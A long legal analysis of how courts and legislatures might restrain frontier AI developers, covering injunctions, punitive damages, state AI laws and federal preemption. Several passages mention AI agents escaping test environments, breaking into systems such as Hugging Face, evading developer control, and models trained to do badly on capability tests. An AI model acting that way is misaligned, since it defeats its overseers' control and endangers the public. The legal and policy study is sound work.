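Past incidents matter more once the judge looks at the evidence. Wagner lost because the harm was considered speculative, and past incidents can be used to answer that objection, at least for harms of the same kind. A plaintiff who alleges a risk of extinction also needs the developers' own warnings, which are most useful when they explain how the disaster would happen. The German judges wanted a mechanism that other experts could examine, so a chief executive's estimate of the probability would not satisfy them on its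 own.

The lack of a required review is the most serious disadvantage for anyone who wants a court to halt AI development. The judges in *Heckler* could stop an experiment without predicting what the bacteria would do, because they only had to compare the agency's work with the statute. If Congress required a federal safety review before a company trained a more powerful model, a judge could likewise stop a training run until the agency had properly reviewed it. Without such a law, the plaintiff has to persuade the judge that the model is too dangerous to build.

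## What could a court order, and would the order work?

Plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe within months need a preliminary injunction (Florida calls it a temporary one), because the trial could be years away. To decide whether to grant one, the judge predicts who will win and compares the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending. A freeze on model development has a better chance under California's rules, and perhaps Florida's, than under the federal ones.

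### The tests for an early order

The federal test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Navy sonar case. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. OpenAI relied on this test when Sumi Kim asked a federal court in Virginia for an emergency order against it and eight other defendants, including Google and Stanford University.

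California judges deciding whether to grant an order weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the harm of refusing the order compared with the harm of granting it. The two factors work on a sliding scale, so a plaintiff with a great deal to lose can get the order with a weaker legal case. But under *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a judge cannot grant it if the plaintiff has no possibility of winning, however great the harm. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), filed for a woman whose former boyfriend was allegedly using ChatGPT to stalk her, cites the leading cases on this test.

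California's attorney general has a further advantage. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that when a government enforces a law that specifically authorises injunctions, and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A company can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI could probably show such harm from a freeze, but not from an order to seal its test environments properly.

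Florida's ordinary test for an injunction resembles the federal one. The state says its consumer protection statute excuses it from proving irreparable harm and, as Sutton reported, from proving that money would be an inadequate remedy.

### Applying the tests to a freeze

An early order is meant to prevent irreparable harm before the trial. Mass death is irreparable, but it may be unlikely to happen that soon. Suppose a judge accepted that frontier AI has a 10% chance of killing millions of people over the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly, and the trial was two years away. The chance of a disaster before trial would be about 2%.

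A 2% chance of harm would fail the federal test, which requires harm to be "likely". The plaintiffs could answer that the crucial event is the creation of a model nobody can control, which might happen before trial even if the deaths came later, but they would still have to show that this event was likely.

In California, a judge who multiplied the probability of harm by its size would find that a 2% chance of millions of deaths outweighs almost any business loss. But California's test also refers to the harm a plaintiff is "likely to sustain". The nonprofits' own injury is diverted staff time, so they would need the judge to count the danger to everyone else.

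The developers' losses would be easier to prove. Anthropic's planned share offering could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide, and much of that value presumably depends on models it has not built yet. California also requires private plaintiffs, but not the state, to post a bond when they win a preliminary injunction. The bond compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. A few months' delay could cost the five companies tens of billions of dollars, and four nonprofits could not guarantee anything close to that. A judge can waive the bond for a plaintiff who cannot afford it, but might hesitate when the potential losses are so large.

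A judge who is unsure can refuse the order and hold the trial sooner. When Elon Musk tried to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that he had not shown he was likely to win, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she offered to try the central claim that autumn because of the public interest, although the whole case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. An early trial would also suit claims about how AI developers contain their models, provided that no catastrophe happened before it.

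### The order that kept one account blocked

The stalking victim who calls herself Jane Doe in court had a far easier case for an early order. Her lawyers said that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and that the company banned him, then restored his access and apologised. She reported him in November. He was later arrested over bomb threats and an alleged assault, and in April 2026 a court ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state.

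She asked the court to make OpenAI cut off his access, stop him from opening new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn other possible victims and the police, and hand over his chat logs. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to produce the logs by 17 April, Bloomberg Government reported. No outlet appears to have reported what happened at the hearing or whether the account stayed locked afterward.

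The order required almost nothing of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account, and the threat to Doe was specific and immediate. A freeze would demand much more of a developer, and the threat behind it would be less specific and less immediate.

### What counts as "more capable"?

The nonprofits want to forbid any system more capable than a company's best current model. But capability varies by task, so a new model might be better at biology and worse at hacking. A company can also make an existing model more capable without retraining it, by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem.

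Each company would have its own baseline, so a company whose best model trailed its competitors' could not build anything as good as what those competitors already sell. If the baseline includes models that a company uses only internally, the judge would have to rely on the company to disclose them. If it excludes them, the company might be in violation on the day the order took effect.

A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but a company could stay below it and still build a stronger model by training more efficiently. A fixed set of tests would measure the model's abilities more directly, but the judge would have to make sure that nobody had trained the model to do badly on them.

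Judge Eumi Lee, of the federal court in northern California, has both denied and granted injunctions against AI companies. In March 2025 she refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' songs, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*. The publishers had listed 500 songs but called the list illustrative, and Lee found the details of their proposed order "elusive and poorly defined". She also worried that retraining could impose unforeseeable costs. In February 2026 she barred OpenAI from calling a feature of its video generator "cameo", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Anyone can check compliance with that order by opening the app.

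In April, another judge barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for AI devices, even though the company had announced in February that it was dropping the name. She doubted that the company meant it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). A judge could be just as sceptical about a voluntary pause in training, although ordering a company to stop research is a much bigger step than ordering it to stop using a brand name.

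### Who would check, and what happens if a company disobeys?

Judges could rely on experts to inspect data centres. The 2002 judgment that settled the government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts, with access to the company's source code, to monitor compliance. A similar committee could watch for large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips. The committee would find it much harder to detect a few engineers letting a model run small experiments on its successor.

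Microsoft had agreed to its committee, but AI developers who opposed an order might dispute every instruction. The judge would then have to resolve technical arguments that could be out of date by the hearing. An outside expert can help, but only the judge can decide what the order means.

California's financial penalties for disobeying a court order are tiny by these companies' standards. A judge can fine a person or company up to $1,000 for each act of contempt and jail an individual for up to five days. If a company intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor can also seek $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A company that ignored the freeze for a year, at one violation a day, would owe about $2.2 million. The threat of jail would probably matter much more, as would the damage that openly defying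 a court would do to a company trying to sell shares.

### Competitors and foreign developers

The San Francisco suit names five American companies. A judge there cannot stop a Chinese laboratory or recall a model whose weights are already public, so a freeze might only change who builds the first uncontrollable system. Judge Otake accepted a similar point about OpenAI's competitors in *Hunt*.

An order would still end the break-ins by those five companies' own agents. But it would do little to prevent extinction, since one reckless developer anywhere might be enough to cause it.

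The plaintiffs can also use the companies' support for slowing down. When Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Four paying subscribers then sued under antitrust law, arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had wanted a narrow government waiver for safety talks between laboratories. A court order binding all the companies would remove the antitrust risk. But it would not bind foreign developers, and the longer the freeze lasted, the more likely they would be to overtake the American companies.

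### Can a Florida judge stop research in California?

A judge with jurisdiction over a company can order it not to do something in another state. But OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so a Florida court can hear only claims related to its business in Florida. Claims about ChatGPT's sales there easily qualify, while a claim about an experiment on an internal model in San Francisco is much less related to that business.

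Enforcement would be difficult too. States must generally honour each other's final judgments, but a temporary injunction is not final, so a California court would not have to enforce Florida's. The Florida judge could still punish OpenAI for disobeying. A ban on selling unapproved new models in Florida would be much easier to defend. It would put some pressure on the company without controlling its research, but it would not protect Floridians from a model that escaped in California.

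### Would a freeze restrain speech?

AI companies have argued in several lawsuits that chatbot output is free speech, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI*. If courts agree, the First Amendment to the US Constitution would limit what they can order. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting told a federal judge in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In *Garcia*, the judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

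The argument also came up in Jane Doe's case. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that kept sex offenders off social media. Judge Kahn apparently did not discuss the issue before ordering OpenAI to block the account, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post, accepted that an emergency order might be justified but was troubled that the man was not a party and could not defend his own rights.

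A freeze on training would raise a different question, because the public has not yet seen any output from a model in training. Developers would argue that building a model is a step towards publishing its output, and that computer code is itself speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, a court could restrain a model because it can break into computers, but not because of the opinions it might express. A developer that publishes its models' weights would have a better free speech claim than one that keeps them secret. An order that stopped researchers from publishing papers would be very hard to defend.

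A federal judge once restrained speech to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". That reasoning would help AI plaintiffs, but Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which authorised such injunctions, and the federal government had asked for one. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Developers could therefore also cite the case to argue that others would continue the work even if a court ordered them to stop.

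### Narrower orders

A court could order safety measures without limiting capability. It could require a developer to submit its test environments to outside audits, report every loss of control to the state within three days, and keep copies of its most dangerous models on machines that no single employee can unlock. Industry leaders have already promised some of this, and an order would make those promises enforceable. The accord they signed with President Trump in September called for internal controls and external auditors, Athrappully reported, so the companies that signed it would find it hard to call audits unreasonable.

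A court order would have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because no judge could tell what would violate it. An order to use "adequate safeguards" against runaway AI could fail for the same reason. But a very precise order could soon be out of date, so the judge would probably need to let the parties return to court to revise it.

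Narrower orders also have a procedural disadvantage in California. An appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a defendant to take new steps, but not one that only forbids something. OpenAI could therefore delay a requirement to hire auditors by appealing, whereas a freeze would usually stay in force unless a court suspended it. To avoid this, a plaintiff could ask for an order worded as a ban, for example on running any test that an outside auditor has not approved. OpenAI would argue that such a ban in effect requires it to hire an auditor.

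These measures would make an escape or a theft less likely, but they would not stop a company from building a stronger model.

### Why damages deter too little

After a disaster, plaintiffs can collect only as much in damages as the developer and its insurers can pay. Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets and $10 billion of insurance. An accident that does $60 billion of damage would ruin it, and one 100 times worse would cost its owners no more.

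Insurance does not raise the limit much. Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay some of the damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes an accident small enough for its victims to sue over, the court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victims' own losses, for the much larger disaster that the same conduct might have caused. The court could award them even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

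In the interview with Filan, Weil imagined a developer whose system carried two risks: a million deaths, at odds of one in 10,000, and human extinction, at odds of one in a million. At $10 million per life, the expected losses are:

| Disaster | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Human extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |

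The developer should therefore expect to pay $81 billion for the risks that victims could never collect on. But it pays only if a smaller accident happens first. If *U* is the expected uncollectable loss and *q* is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the punitive award has to be

*D* = *U* / *q*

If the chance of a smaller accident were 10%, the award would be $810 billion, nearly all of it from the one-in-a-million guess about extinction. If the court counted only the risk of a million deaths, the award would be $10 billion, about as much as an insurer would cover.

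Weil would also adjust the award according to how much the precautions against the harm that occurred would reduce the catastrophic risk. If an AI agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's records, the precautions that would have prevented this might also prevent a much worse escape, so the punitive damages should be high. If a chatbot gives someone bad tax advice, fixing the problem would do little to prevent extinction, so the award should be low. Without this adjustment, a developer might spend its money on eliminating small, embarrassing accidents and do nothing about the catastrophic risk.

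### Would the awards work?

Current law would not allow awards of this size. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, though executives' warnings might help prove that a company knowingly disregarded a serious danger. The US Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's actual loss. If the hospital lost $50 million, even the $10 billion award would be 200 times its loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury cannot use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. A legislature could drop the malice requirement but could not remove these constitutional limits.

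Filan asked whether juries could make such calculations. Weil answered that the calculations do not have to be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. He added that juries would not have to agree on the overall chance of human extinction, only on what the developer should have thought about the particular system when deploying it, and that the way the system failed would be evidence.

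His answer leaves out the bankruptcy problem. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and half of all juries award $20 billion while the other half award nothing. The average award is right, but a company worth $10 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $5 billion. Awards therefore deter less when juries disagree more widely.

The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones, and on developers expecting them to. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will award the punitive damages. Weil accepts that liability after the event has limits and suggests adding measures that need legislation, such as compulsory insurance. An insurer would then have to approve the risk before training began. But it would probably refuse to cover losses far above $10 billion, so lawmakers would have to either require less cover than the danger warrants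 or effectively ban the work.

Weil would rather rely on liability than on detailed safety rules because nobody, including the government, yet knows which precautions would make an advanced system safe. A company facing the full expected cost of the harm it could cause might decide on its own to wait six months for better tools. This is an advantage over an injunction because no judge has to define "more capable".

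### What a lawsuit can change without a final order

Developers may change their behaviour long before a judgment, as OpenAI did when it suspended the account of Doe's alleged stalker.

Discovery can be burdensome even for a rich company. In a copyright case in New York, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all the output from users' ChatGPT conversations. Another judge refused to relax the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The parties later agreed on narrower terms in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), under which OpenAI kept saving output from accounts linked to certain domains. A judge in an AI safety case could similarly make a developer keep its agents' activity logs and its staff's messages about warning signs. The plaintiffs' experts would see these records, though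 the public might not, since courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential.

Lawsuits and disclosures to investors also affect each other. Anthropic warned of uninsurable losses in its filing of 10 November, and two days later the nonprofits cited that warning in their complaint. A disclosure that protects a company against claims by its investors can therefore help other plaintiffs. The prospect of a freeze could also lower Anthropic's share price, and a 1% fall would take $14 billion off its $1.4 trillion valuation. That gives the company a reason to show investors that its safety measures would satisfy a judge.

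Insurers can add to the pressure. Cyber insurers already ask customers to adopt particular security measures, and they could do the same with AI laboratories. Insurers have less influence over a company rich enough to go without insurance.

Settlement is probably the quickest way for a plaintiff to win lasting changes. Meta offered $18 billion to settle states' claims over child safety, which Florida and New Mexico rejected, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Those claims concern children the states say Meta has already harmed, so plaintiffs suing over a future catastrophe would have less bargaining power. California's case over the Hugging Face break-in has a better chance of settling, because OpenAI could accept outside inspections without giving up its next model. If the two sides put the terms into a court judgment, as Microsoft did, a judge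 could enforce them. The nonprofits would find it harder to settle, since their main demand is that the companies stop building stronger models.

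## Do statutes open the courts to these claims or close them?

A legislature can settle much of this question before a top court does. It can write the standard of care that judges say they lack, decide who may enforce it, or abolish a claim, even one already in court. The American states with frontier AI laws have given developers new duties and assigned enforcement to their attorneys general.

### State laws on frontier AI

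California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and one that evades the control of its developer or user. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

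California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not forbid a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, and a company that publishes an unambitious plan and follows it has mostly complied.

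New York came closer to creating a duty that a court could apply directly. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. They also let the state's financial services department write rules for developers, so New York's standards may become more precise. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going further than the other two laws because it requires a yearly independent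 audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Private suits to enforce the statute | No express bar | Barred | Barred |

The last row matters most to the nonprofits in San Francisco. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California reserved SB 53's penalties for its attorney general but, unlike New York and Illinois, did not expressly rule out private suits. The nonprofits can therefore try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of SB 53. The developers would answer that by giving the penalties to one official, lawmakers showed they did not want charities to enforce the same duties. The Daily Herald reported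 that Illinois lawmakers added their ban on private suits by amendment, so they clearly considered whether to allow them.

None of the three laws takes away an ordinary negligence claim, but they do make some evidence harder to get. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a plaintiff would have to obtain them through discovery.

### How a statute can supply the standard

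Under the doctrine of negligence *per se*, California presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and the breach caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Suppose a developer's published plan says that it will test its most dangerous models only on sealed machines, but its staff ignore the plan, and an agent escapes and shuts down a hospital. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own plan, and a jury can tell whether it did, so the judge would not have to decide how capable AI should be.

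This is a good answer to the objection that courts have no workable standard for AI, but it has two weaknesses. The presumption applies only after an injury, so it does not help someone who sues beforehand, and the standard comes from the defendant's own plan. The developer might also argue that SB 53 was meant to inform the public about risks, not to protect individual hospital patients.

A developer that followed its plan would offer that as proof of reasonable care. Courts ordinarily treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence, because a statute usually sets a minimum. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legislature makes it one, or if federal law overrides any stricter duty under state law.

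### California's ban on blaming the AI

Another California law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, helps plaintiffs after an accident. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, and any injured person can rely on it in a civil suit. If one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and wiped a clinic's records, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

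The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, which is often the more natural defence. The law creates no new duty of care and applies only where AI has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it offers almost nothing to a plaintiff who fears harm from a future model.

### Product liability and negligence in the European Union

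The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective AI products, but it gave up on a plan to make negligence suits easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into their own law. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

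The directive also removes countries' option to cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The change could matter after a disaster with thousands of victims.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they did not use for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it over July's break-in. Victims of a model that its developer had never put on the market could not claim either, which leaves out much of the danger from training and testing. In most member states, a maker can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI developers will find that defence attractive, since nobody fully understands how their models work. The directive offers only compensation, so a claimant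 cannot use it to stop a company from building a model.

The abandoned proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, dealt with negligence. It would have let judges order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans who claim that a developer breached its duty of care must still rely on national law and on any help national judges give them with proof.

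### Section 230

In the United States, the best-known law protecting technology companies from lawsuits is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 after the ruling against Prodigy. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A social network can use it as a defense if it is sued over a threat that a user posted. The law fits a chatbot less well because the chatbot composes its own answers. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

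Section 230 is a smaller obstacle to claims about loss of control than to claims about what chatbots tell people. A developer would have hardly any argument for immunity if its agent had broken into a computer, because that is not publishing. It would have a better argument if its chatbot had only quoted a web page about growing a pathogen.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without a statute, though a president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and it cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal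 Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no such power.

The pressure has had some effect, though no court has ruled on these theories. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. In Utah, a frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

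The suits against developers rest mainly on general laws. In March, the White House proposed to Congress that states keep their general laws for protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud, but that they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Florida and the nonprofits want to use general laws to control development, so both sides could cite the proposals in their favor.

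### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of $10 million a day, far more than California's penalties for contempt.

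The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether they were reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This would give courts a legal standard written for frontier AI, which they now lack, but it requires much the same weighing as nuisance law and leaves the verifier to estimate the risk, which is the hard part. Verifiers would be immune from almost all suits over a catastrophe. Developers would have no such immunity, but if one went bankrupt, its victims could rarely sue the verifier instead.

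The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. General laws that do not single out AI developers would survive. The preemption section does not mention tort claims, but it covers an "order" as well as a law.

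Under that wording, the orders a judge is most likely to grant, such as outside audits and prompt incident reports, fall within the three areas. So does Florida's demand that a third party approve new models, because the bill specifically covers approvals required as a condition of development. The nonprofits' freeze falls outside all three, although it would interfere with AI development much more. Plaintiffs would argue that an order under a consumer protection or nuisance statute only enforces a general law.

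Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how judges might read such a bill. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that burst during heart surgery. The Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred his tort claims, because a jury's verdict can impose a requirement. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a worker at a nuclear fuel plant was contaminated with plutonium. Federal law reserves the regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government, but the Court held that it did not bar a state-law award of $10 million in punitive damages. *Silkwood* suggests that a claim for money has a fair chance of surviving federal safety regulation, but an order telling a laboratory how to operate would look much more like the state regulation that Congress had forbidden.

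### Where the bills in Congress stand

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Obernolte said on 22 November that a bipartisan bill could still pass this year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). He meant the Great American AI Act, which grew out of a draft that would bar states for three years from passing laws aimed at model development. If courts applied this ban to lawsuits, it would be worse for plaintiffs than the FRONTIER Act. In June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

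The election changed the prospects for both bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control the House and Senate from January, and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Another House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

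A compromise on preemption could protect the chatbot suits and still deprive plaintiffs of claims over catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But Keith reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. If even an opponent of broad preemption accepts that division, Congress might adopt it.

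### Bills to limit developers' liability

Illinois also considered making compliance a defence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

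A merely careless developer would therefore have been liable for an accident that injured 99 people but not for one that injured 100. The bill's supporters could defend this difference by saying that unlimited liability for a disaster might drive companies out of the business, whereas ordinary accidents are insurable. But a developer could have qualified for the protection easily, since it could write the protocol itself. The developer also had to publish the report when it released the model, so it is unclear how the bill would have applied to a model that escaped before release.

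Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Six weeks later, the governor signed the audit law instead.

The White House wants a different limit, which would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Congress passed a similar law for guns in 2005, barring most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products and requiring courts to dismiss those already pending. Twenty years later, the Supreme Court unanimously relied on that statute to end a suit by Mexico. A similar law for AI would defeat most claims over a terrorist's use of a model, but not a claim over an agent that escaped by itself. New Zealand's parliament has also barred tort claims over climate change,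 including those already pending.

### Caps and compensation funds

Congress can also limit what victims recover without abolishing their claims. In 1957, private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million, while a government study estimated that the worst accident would cause $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for any one accident at the total, $560 million, which was 8% of that estimate.

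People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap before any accident. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court found that they had standing because the plants would heat nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal use, and would probably not exist without the cap. The Court then upheld the Act, holding that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage a new industry and that victims got a fair substitute, since they were guaranteed money and a promise that Congress would act if the fund ran out. The cap is now about $16 billion, and the owners of all the country's reactors would together pay most of it after an accident.

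A similar scheme for AI would partly solve the problem of the bankrupt developer, because other developers would contribute to the payments. It would also weaken each company's reason to prevent a loss above the cap. Price-Anderson came with federal licensing of every reactor, so an AI version without licensing would give developers the nuclear industry's protection without its regulation.

Congress can limit liability even after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it capped the airlines' liability at their insurance coverage and created a fund for victims who agreed not to sue the airlines. The fund paid about $7 billion, and 97% of the families of the dead took part.

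Fewer than a hundred families sued instead. In 2003 a federal judge in New York, Alvin Hellerstein, held that the airlines and their security contractors owed a duty of care to people in the buildings, even though those people were strangers to them and terrorists had done the killing. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would cite that ruling. But every family that sued over a death settled, the last in 2011, and no jury decided whether the airlines had been careless.
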